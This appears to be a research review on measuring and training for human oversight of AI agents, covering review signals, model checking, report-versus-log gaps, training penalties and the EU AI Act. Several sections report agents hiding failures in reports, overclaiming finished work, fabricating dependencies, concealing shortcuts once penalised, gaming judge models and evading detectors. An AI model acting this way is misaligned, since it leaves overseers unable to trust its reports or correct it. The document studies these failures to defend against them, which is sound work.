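The share of people who stop the agent within the intervention window is a better figure to report than the average response time, which can badly mislead because it leaves out people who never respond. Suppose ten people supervise an agent and the window is 60 seconds. Seven stop it after 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 seconds, and three never notice the problem. The average among those who responded is 35 seconds, well within the window, although 30% of the group failed.

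An automatic stop would be faster, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that someone must specify its triggers in advance, which is often impossible when an agent works in new situations. Undoing the damage also requires a known safe state to go back to. If someone halts a data transfer midway, both the old database and the new one may be unusable.

### Signs in how people review

Planted faults and timed tests interrupt real work, so employers may prefer to look for warning signs in ordinary logs. Mitchell and colleagues propose three:

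- Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or fails to rise as the agent's work becomes more complex.
- The user disagrees with the agent less often as the session goes on or the work gets harder.
- The user stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.

The evidence for review time is mixed. In Hutchison and colleagues' study, students who looked at suggestions for longer failed somewhat fewer checks, but the correlation was only −0.26. Dissanayake and colleagues found a much clearer difference. Their participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Participants probably spent some of the extra time fixing the defect, so the gap overstates how well review time alone could have predicted detection.

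Activity is an even less reliable guide. In the same study, participants weren't typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43% on tasks where they didn't fix it. A tool that counted keystrokes might have identified the wrong people as inattentive. Screen recordings have a similar problem, according to *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), because someone can leave a window open while looking elsewhere, or read without touching anything. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements, heart activity and breathing, but none of these reliably showed whether a participant would find the defect.

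People's confidence was a poor guide, but their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who found one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they found the defect. These ratings were useful only for comparing the same person across tasks, since people who generally gave high ratings did not check more than others.

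The other signs have innocent explanations too. A user may disagree less because the agent has improved, or ask fewer questions because they know the code better. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed chose to check low-stakes work less, which is a sensible use of their time. A fall in review time would be more worrying if the same person also began to miss planted errors.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that logging any of this is workplace surveillance, and an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Staff who knew that their manager counted the seconds before each approval could leave the prompt open while doing something else. Reporting only team averages would protect individuals and weaken this incentive, but it would also hide how each person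 compares with their own past, which seems to be the most useful comparison. Mitchell and colleagues do not resolve this trade-off.

### Searching for mode confusion by computer

Designers can find some problems before anyone uses the system. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) describes the machine and the user's understanding of it as two sets of rules, then has a computer follow both through every possible sequence of events. If the two disagree, the computer prints the steps that led to the disagreement.

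The 60-second limit that Claude Code briefly had in July 2026 is a small example. The agent has two modes, working and waiting for an answer, and the user assumes that only an answer ends the wait.

| Agent's mode / mode the user assumes | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Working / working | The agent asks a question | Waiting / waiting |
| Waiting / waiting | The user answers | Working / working |
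| Waiting / waiting | 60 seconds pass | **Working / waiting** |

The search finds the mismatch in only two steps, a question followed by a minute of silence. If the designer removes the time limit, only the two matching combinations remain, so this particular confusion cannot occur.

Rushby's own example comes from a simulated flight. The captain had set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and stop there. As the aircraft approached that height, the autopilot switched to a mode for levelling off, which also cancelled the stored instruction to stop. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode, so the aircraft kept climbing until the captain levelled it off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign that the instruction had been cancelled was a label disappearing from the display.

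The computer found this sequence in 0.24 seconds. It then found a new mismatch in a repair that two other researchers had worked out by hand. After further changes, it checked all seven states the system could reach and found no mismatch.

Rushby also modelled a pilot who sometimes misremembers the mode. A light showing whether the instruction was still active prevented surprises, provided the pilot checked it before every action. The analysis can't show whether real pilots would check it that often.

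In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (2019), Byrnes and Sturton used model checking to look for points where a driver could not tell what state a system was in. They found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for a clear interface.

Model checking shows that a confusion can happen, but not how often it does. The analyst must also guess what users believe, although manuals and training materials help. With AI agents, the method suits the fixed software around the model, such as permission modes, time limits and stop buttons, but it can't list everything the model might do.

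### Comparing the display with the log

A second method that needs no human subjects is to check how much of an agent's record reaches the user. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 37 coding tasks. At four points in each task, a model wrote questions about what had happened so far, such as which tests had failed or what risks remained. The same model then answered 4,799 of these questions after reading different amounts of material.

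| What the model read | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports to the user | 52.0% |
| Everything visible in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

In one task, the agent noticed that changing a password could later cause a server error on the user's other devices, but its reports never conveyed this. Agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked directly, but a user has to know there is something to ask about.

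Many of the lost facts would be clutter, so Xu and colleagues had two models pick out the questions that mattered for supervision. On the questions both picked, the gap between the reports and the full record was still 36 points. Two human annotators also examined a sample of the lost facts and found that, most often, the report had mentioned the matter but given too little detail to answer the question. Adding a bare mention to such reports made no detectable difference.

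Simple counts of how much an agent reports call for caution. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions of real developers and found that the agent's final report referred to about one action in 11. Such a low share is not necessarily alarming, because the count gives the same weight to opening a file as to deleting one, and a useful summary leaves out most routine steps. The share also did not depend on whether the session later needed human correction.

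They also found that when agents departed from their stated plans, the agents' reports tended to resemble the plan more and the actual work less. A user who approved the plan could then read a report that seems to confirm the agent followed it, even though the agent did something else.

Both studies relied on models for much of the grading, which can produce errors. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims from agents' reports by hand and judged that the log supported 36 of them. The model had accepted 66, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts on whether claims were true. Xu and colleagues' human checks of their scoring found no such bias. But their readers were models, which don't tire or skip pages, so people would probably pick up less than 73.6% from a long terminal history.

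### Isolating the agent's part in the loss

If users miss a fault, the cause could be the interface, their habits or the agent. Comparing two products doesn't show which, because the model, the surrounding software and often the users all differ. To measure the agent's effect, a researcher has to keep everything else the same.

For the shop, the researcher could prepare two recordings of the same job, with the same display, fault and 412 deleted orders. In one, the agent reports that its first attempt failed and that it loosened the filter. In the other, it retries without saying so and reports only the total. Each participant sees one version, chosen at random, and decides whether to accept the work. Other participants see versions without a fault, so that the researcher can measure the false-alarm rate. Because the deletions are identical, any difference in detection must come from what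 the agent disclosed. The formal definition of observation interference likewise compares actions that have the same effect on the world.

Adding a second display would show how far better design can make up for a quiet agent. With invented results:

| Share of users who catch the fault | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports the failed attempt | 60% | 70% |
| Agent retries quietly | 30% | 60% |

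The agent's silence lowers detection by 30 percentage points with the basic display but by 10 with the detailed one. The damage depends on what else the user can see, so the researcher can't assign the agent a single share of the blame. To measure the effect of habit, the researcher could also randomly assign people to get either five or 50 harmless prompts before the fault.

The required sample sizes are manageable. If each person sees one fault, about 40 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 30% in the share who notice it. Detecting a fall from 60% to 45% would take about 170 people per group.

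Existing experiments come close to this design. Wen and colleagues compared people's judgements before and after training a model, but the training changed the model's answers, so the later mistakes may simply have been harder to spot. Xu and colleagues kept the agent's work and the questions fixed and rewrote only its reports, at about the same total length. The share of questions that model readers answered correctly rose from 67% to 75%. Whoever rewrote the reports had access to the full record, so the gain shows what better reporting could achieve, at least for model readers.

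Participants can't interrupt a recorded agent or ask it questions. A live agent would be more realistic, but it would behave differently each time, so the comparison would need many more participants. Neither version tests whether the agent intended to hide anything.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, and interpret, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

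These rules do not apply yet. The EU gave final approval to a delay in June 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the rules for high-risk systems will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028.

Article 14 specifies no minimum catch rate, maximum time to stop or method for measuring awareness. Technical standards could fill this gap, and Gardhouse and colleagues report that those for high-risk systems were due in the last quarter of 2026. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) argues for agreeing on standards for individual operators soon, because awareness will become harder to measure as people work with more automation and AI.

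Gardhouse and colleagues also criticise Article 14 because it relies on people being able to follow an agent in real time, and on someone being able to halt it or reverse what it has done. They find a gap in who has to act, too. The company that provides a system must build in oversight measures or specify them for the organisation using it. That organisation must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, but it has no clear duty to put complex measures into practice. Even these duties won't apply to many agents, because the Act classes systems as high-risk mainly by their intended use, and tidying a small shop's database is unlikely to qualify.

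## Penalising the behaviour in training

If researchers can measure how far an agent lowers its overseer's chance of catching a fault, developers could subtract that loss from the agent's reward during training. The simplest version is

reward = T − λ × L

Here T is the score for the task, L is the measured loss of the overseer's ability to detect and stop faults, and λ (lambda) is the weight given to that loss. Suppose that 60% of shop owners catch the wrongly deleted orders when the agent reports its failed attempt, but only 30% do when it retries quietly. L is then 0.3 for retrying quietly. If users score a report 0.2 higher when it omits the failed attempt, training favours the open report only when λ is above 0.2/0.3, about 0.67.

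### What a developer has to supply

A penalty for reducing a human's ability to notice problems and intervene needs a baseline to measure the reduction against. Compared with an agent that does nothing, almost any useful work counts as a reduction, because an idle agent gives its owner nothing to miss. Even a helpful summary counts as one when compared with an agent that reports everything. Emmons and colleagues' definition of observation interference suggests a better baseline: the most informative action that would have had the same effect on the world. However, this baseline ignores speed and would penalise an assistant for helpfully removing incompatible versions of CUDA from a list.

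If training takes 100,000 runs and a person needs five minutes to review each, the reviews take more than 8,000 hours, so a model would have to stand in for most of the people. A model that doesn't get tired would underestimate the harm done by long reports, so the developer would need to check it regularly against real overseers, including tired ones. Mitchell and colleagues similarly accept training on human preferences only if someone audits the approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality.

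Penalising this behaviour requires a way to detect, in each run, whether the agent hid a problem. Detection is easy when the developer planted the fault. In other runs, a program or a second model has to compare the agent's report with the log.

### How large the penalty must be

A simplified version of the formula shows how the penalty's effect depends on the detector. Suppose a hidden failure scores 0.8 and a reported one 0.3, and the agent loses P points whenever the detector catches it hiding a failure. If the detector catches a share q of hidden failures, hiding scores 0.8 − qP on average. Reporting therefore scores higher than hiding only when qP is greater than 0.5.

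In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the human testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. These block rates are only stand-ins for the catch rate here. The last column assumes that the detector also wrongly flags 5% of honest reports, which changes the condition to (q − 0.05)P > 0.5.

| Hidden failures caught | Penalty needed, no false alarms | Penalty needed, 5% false alarms |
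|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | above 3.7 | above 5.8 |
| 89% | above 0.56 | above 0.60 |

With the weak detector, a large penalty also lowers the average score for honest reports of failure. At a penalty of 6, an honest report scores 0.3 − 0.05 × 6 = 0 on average. If refusing the job also scores 0, the agent has no reason to attempt anything it might fail at. If the detector flagged honest reports as often as hidden failures, no penalty would work.

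The average catch rate can also mislead, because the agent may learn which failures the detector misses. If a detector catches 89% of hidden failures but never those inside scripts, the agent can hide failures there at no risk, whatever the penalty. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent could keep its problems out of view if it can predict what its overseer won't inspect. Random audits would help. If people thoroughly examined 10% of runs and the agent couldn't tell which, every kind of hidden failure would carry at least a 10% risk of being caught, and a penalty above 5 would deter the agent from hiding them. Lang and colleagues mention a similar compromise, in which raters see everything in a few runs and only part of the rest.

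### What researchers have tried

Researchers have mostly tested parts of this idea, and some of the tests took place far from any real agent.

| Approach | Where researchers tested it | People in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting ratings for what raters can't see | Tiny simulated tasks | None |
| Penalties on side effects | Grid worlds and a simulated game | None |
| Rewards for preserving human influence | Language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters | 18 programmers |
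| Training for checkable work | Language models on school maths and short programs | Some, on the maths |
| Separate rewards for honest reports | Language models, including GPT-5 Thinking | None |

None of these tests measured whether people supervising an agent at work caught more of its faults.

### Correcting the ratings

Lang and colleagues tried to correct the ratings, which would make a separate penalty unnecessary. Ordinary RLHF treats a rating as the value of the run. Their version treats it as the rater's average of the values of all the runs that could have produced the same log, then searches for run values that would explain the ratings. This requires knowing how likely the rater thinks each run is.

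A test of the corrected training used a simulated rater and four versions of the CUDA and NumPy installation tasks. Standard training produced the wrong behaviour in all four. The corrected training produced the right behaviour in three, but in the fourth the agent still hid its errors.

The correction failed there because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and gives the log 11 points. That rating fits if both kinds of success are worth 11, but it fits equally well if a success with errors left visible is worth 0 and one with errors suppressed is worth 22. An agent trained on the second set of values would suppress errors every time. More ratings of the same logs can't show which values are right. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the correction's three successes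 to luck, because the ratings were similarly ambiguous in that case.

Where no ambiguity remains, they prove that small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values. A developer would still need to know what a rater believes after reading a long log, and people don't form a belief about every event it contains.

### Penalties on side effects

Other proposals penalise an agent for changing more of the world than its task requires. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty for making situations harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. An agent would lose points for deleting the only copy of a file, but would lose few for moving it, because someone could move it back.

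Their work shows that a poorly chosen baseline can create harmful incentives. If the shop's agent compares the database with its state at the start of the job, new customer orders count as changes, and the agent can reduce its penalty by blocking them. If it compares the database with what would have happened had it never acted, it can reduce its penalty by restoring the test orders after collecting its reward. In their small grid worlds, comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems.

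Alexander Turner and colleagues later penalised any change in how well the agent could pursue other goals. In one grid world, the penalty stopped an agent from disabling its off switch. In 2020 they extended the method to SafeLife, a larger simulated environment based on Conway's Game of Life.

A penalty like this could make agents more reluctant to delete things, which would give overseers more time. But it measures changes to the world and largely ignores what anyone knows about them. An agent that suppresses an error message changes almost nothing in the database, so it would receive almost no penalty. The developer could count the overseer's knowledge as part of the world, but would then need the same model of overseers as before.

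### Rewards for human influence

A developer can reward the agent for leaving the person in control, instead of penalising it when the person loses control. "Empowerment" measures how much someone's choices affect what happens next. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. A person with four equally likely choices that lead to four different outcomes has two bits of empowerment. If the agent makes every choice lead to the same outcome, the person has zero bits.

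Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied this to language models that suggest code. Earlier work had mostly used grid worlds and video games. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence while typing something predictable, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. To build the training examples, they took existing programs and kept the longest continuation to which a language model assigned a high enough probability.

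Eighteen programmers tried the trained assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit, and fourteen said they preferred the trained one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained one, and each was about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, versus 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The study used only competitive programming problems. It also didn't test whether people noticed faults, so it's still a guess that shorter suggestions that stop at a decision are easier to check.

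The measure is less suitable for permission prompts. The more predictable a person's answer is, the less information it can carry. If nothing else predicts the answer, the response to a prompt that users approve 97% of the time carries at most 0.19 bits, while the response to a plan that they reject 39% of the time carries up to 0.96. That fits the impression that people take plans more seriously. But someone who answered every prompt by tossing a coin would score a full bit, so a high score doesn't show that the person used any judgement.

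Ellis and colleagues suggest that agents could also take an action automatically when the person would predictably have taken it. That could weaken oversight. An agent trained this way would predict approval from a user who clicks through every prompt, so it might stop asking the people who most need a reason to check its actions.

### Training for work that others can check

In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write solutions to school maths problems that a much weaker model could check. The stronger model sometimes had to write correct solutions that convinced the checker and sometimes wrong ones that fooled it, while the checker learned to tell them apart. People with little time also became better at judging the solutions written to be correct and checkable. However, the stronger model solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get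 the answer right.

The researchers trained the checker using the known answers to maths problems, but an agent's claim that nothing went wrong is harder to check. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied this problem with two small open models that had to judge whether short programs were correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program failed, which a computer could confirm. Or it could answer "correct", which earned a fixed reward without any check. For the shop's agent, answering "buggy" would be like naming a real order it had deleted, which the owner can look up, and answering "correct" would be like saying that it deleted only test orders.

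On a buggy program, a model gets a reward of b for calling the program correct, an answer that isn't checked. If it tries to prove the fault instead, it gets a reward of r when it finds a valid example, which happens with probability p, so its average reward is pr. The model should therefore stay honest when pr/b is above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven settings, including code, logic puzzles and school maths, and honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run where pr/b was above 1.

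Honesty sometimes survived just below the line too, because the model got better at proving faults before it gave up. This happened only when a checker confirmed each proof. When the researchers gave rewards at random, with the same average reward at the start, honesty collapsed in every run below the line. They recommend starting with a generous reward and reducing it once the model has improved. On the harder logic puzzles, this kept honesty at 67% or more, compared with 47% or less for models trained at the same reward ratio without the generous phase.

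Rewarding confirmed faults too heavily also did harm. When pr/b was 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. When pr/b was 2, they recognised about as many as before training. One of the models had a 73.5% chance of proving a fault at the start, so the reward for a confirmed fault would have to be about 1.4 times the reward for an unchecked "correct" to keep it honest. Making it more than about three times as large would probably lead the model to raise too many false alarms.

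A simple detector was fitted to the model's internal activity before training. On the easier logic puzzles, it could still read the right answer from that activity after the model had stopped giving it, so the model still had the information.

### Paying for honest reports

Claiming to have finished a job takes an agent much less work than finishing it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents that had read less than a tenth of a set of files claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of them. A reward based on the final report could encourage such claims, though the paper didn't test whether training had caused them.

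One remedy is to score the report separately from the work. In 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to add a "confession" after its answer, saying where it had failed to follow instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and admitting a fault didn't lower the score for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. In the worked example above, the agent would keep its 0.8 and get extra reward for admitting the failure, instead of losing 0.5. The answer could still mislead, so the method helps only if someone reads the confession.

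Without a reward for admitting failure, a model's honesty about it may depend on chance. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the same small model 20 times on an arithmetic game, rewarding only correct answers. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Even different rounding in the computer's arithmetic could change the result. A developer who retrains a model would therefore have to test its honesty again.

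A clear rule made behaviour far more consistent. The researchers taught the model to say "Thanks for the question" without specifying when, and after further training, it used the phrase between 0% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the model should say it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly after further training. But this rule was much simpler than any rule a developer could write about disclosure.

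Feng and colleagues also found that a reward can't bring back a report that the model has stopped producing altogether, because training only strengthens behaviour that sometimes occurs. They tried penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. This roughly halved the spread between runs of the small model, but the model also solved somewhat fewer problems. In a larger model, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and unmentioned failures fell from 21% to 2%. The method preserves whatever habit the model starts with, so it would do little for a model that already hides its failures. In smaller tests, other model families showed less spread between runs.

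### How the penalty can go wrong

**Too many notifications.** If the measure rewards each fact that reaches the overseer, the shop's agent scores highest by sending a separate message about each of the 412 deletions. A stand-in overseer that reads every message with fresh attention would give this a high score. Real owners might notice less, since Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands more often later in a session. The developer should score whole sessions, using overseers who tire as people do.

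An agent can lengthen the intervention window by waiting needlessly. Waiting ten seconds after each of 200 steps would add 33 minutes to a job, when perhaps only one step needed a pause. The penalty should count only the time before actions that are hard to undo. Otherwise developers would probably lower λ to regain speed, and lose the useful pauses too.

**Exploiting the overseer model.** A model that stands in for an overseer has its own weaknesses. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict what an agent would see after an action. It could learn to insert praise for its own prediction, which raised its score from a judge model without improving the prediction. The researchers based part of the reward on fixed rules that praise couldn't influence. An agent might likewise learn that its overseer model accepts any report containing the words "all checks passed". Checking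 that claim against the log would be a better safeguard than asking a second model whether it sounds convincing.

**Penalising the behaviour can make it harder to see.** *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related words appeared, fell by 61% during training. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

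If the shortcuts increased by 26%, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end. The unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. Anyone who judged the training by the model's words would have wrongly thought it was working.

This was a small run and not part of any released model. But Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which makes the penalty the likely cause. Google now avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

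A grader that deducts points whenever an agent's report contains the word "failed" could teach the agent to leave the word out. To avoid this, the grader has to penalise mismatches between the report and an independent record, and it must never penalise admitting a failure more than omitting it.

### What developers ask of agents in writing

Developers also write documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. The table compares the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec that added rules for agents with the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026.

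| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Keep them small, prefer steps that someone can reverse, and ask if the user might object | Take special care before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth its cost |
| Reporting | Tell the user about side effects and be honest about actions taken | Be honest about what was and wasn't done, how certain the conclusions are, and any mistakes |
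| Human oversight | Stay within an agreed scope, including when to check in, and don't evade shutdown | Don't undermine people's legitimate ability to oversee and correct AI, even where other values seem to conflict |

The Model Spec relies more on agreeing the limits of a job beforehand. The constitution leaves more to Claude's judgement on ordinary steps, and encourages Claude to keep working on long jobs by making its choices clear and reversible. But the constitution ranks support for human oversight above nearly everything else. The two documents would lead to much the same behaviour in the shop. The agent should make a backup or ask before deleting live orders, and should report that it loosened the filter.

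Both documents are clearer about what the agent should do than about what the user should know afterwards. An agent could arguably comply by mentioning the looser filter late in a report, where the user may miss it.

Written instructions seem helpful but unreliable. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) studied agents that set up software and sometimes invented a replacement for a missing component. In one test, the setup appeared to succeed only because the agent had invented a replacement. Prompts telling agents not to replace missing components made them do it less often but didn't stop them. Training on a written rule may work better, but it still needs a grader that can tell when the agent has broken the rule, so the problem of the detector remains.

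### Limits that don't depend on training

Delays, undo functions and logs that the agent can't edit work whether or not the model is honest. They also keep working when the developer retrains the model, which matters if honesty can vary as much between training runs as Feng and colleagues found.

Limits such as delays have to be enforced where the action takes effect, because an agent can bypass a delay that exists only on a website, as happened to PocketOS. Similarly, if the hosting service writes the log and the agent's account has no permission to change it, the log will still include any deletions the agent leaves out of its report.

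Software can't undo some actions, such as sending an email or revealing a customer's address to a stranger, and a 24-hour delay on every command would make an agent useless. Fixed limits also do little to prevent an agent from leaving a fact the user needs out of a report. Developers have to rely on better displays and training to prevent such omissions.

Software limits and training also support each other. A protected log gives the detector a reliable record to compare reports with. If that raised its catch rate from 13.6% to 89%, the penalty needed in the worked example would fall from 3.7 to 0.56. An undo function gives an owner who reads an honest report time to reverse the mistake. If an agent wrongly deleted real orders in 100 shops, then under the same invented probabilities as before, about 60 owners would notice in time after an open report, compared with about 30 after a quiet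 retry.

| Shops that lose orders for good | No undo | 24-hour undo |
|---|---|---|
| Agent retries quietly | 100 | 70 |
| Agent reports the failed attempt | 100 | 40 |

Training the agent to report honestly saves the orders of another 30 shops, but only if there is an undo function. Without one, these orders are gone before anyone reads the report. For deletions, developers should therefore add the undo function before training the agent to report honestly.
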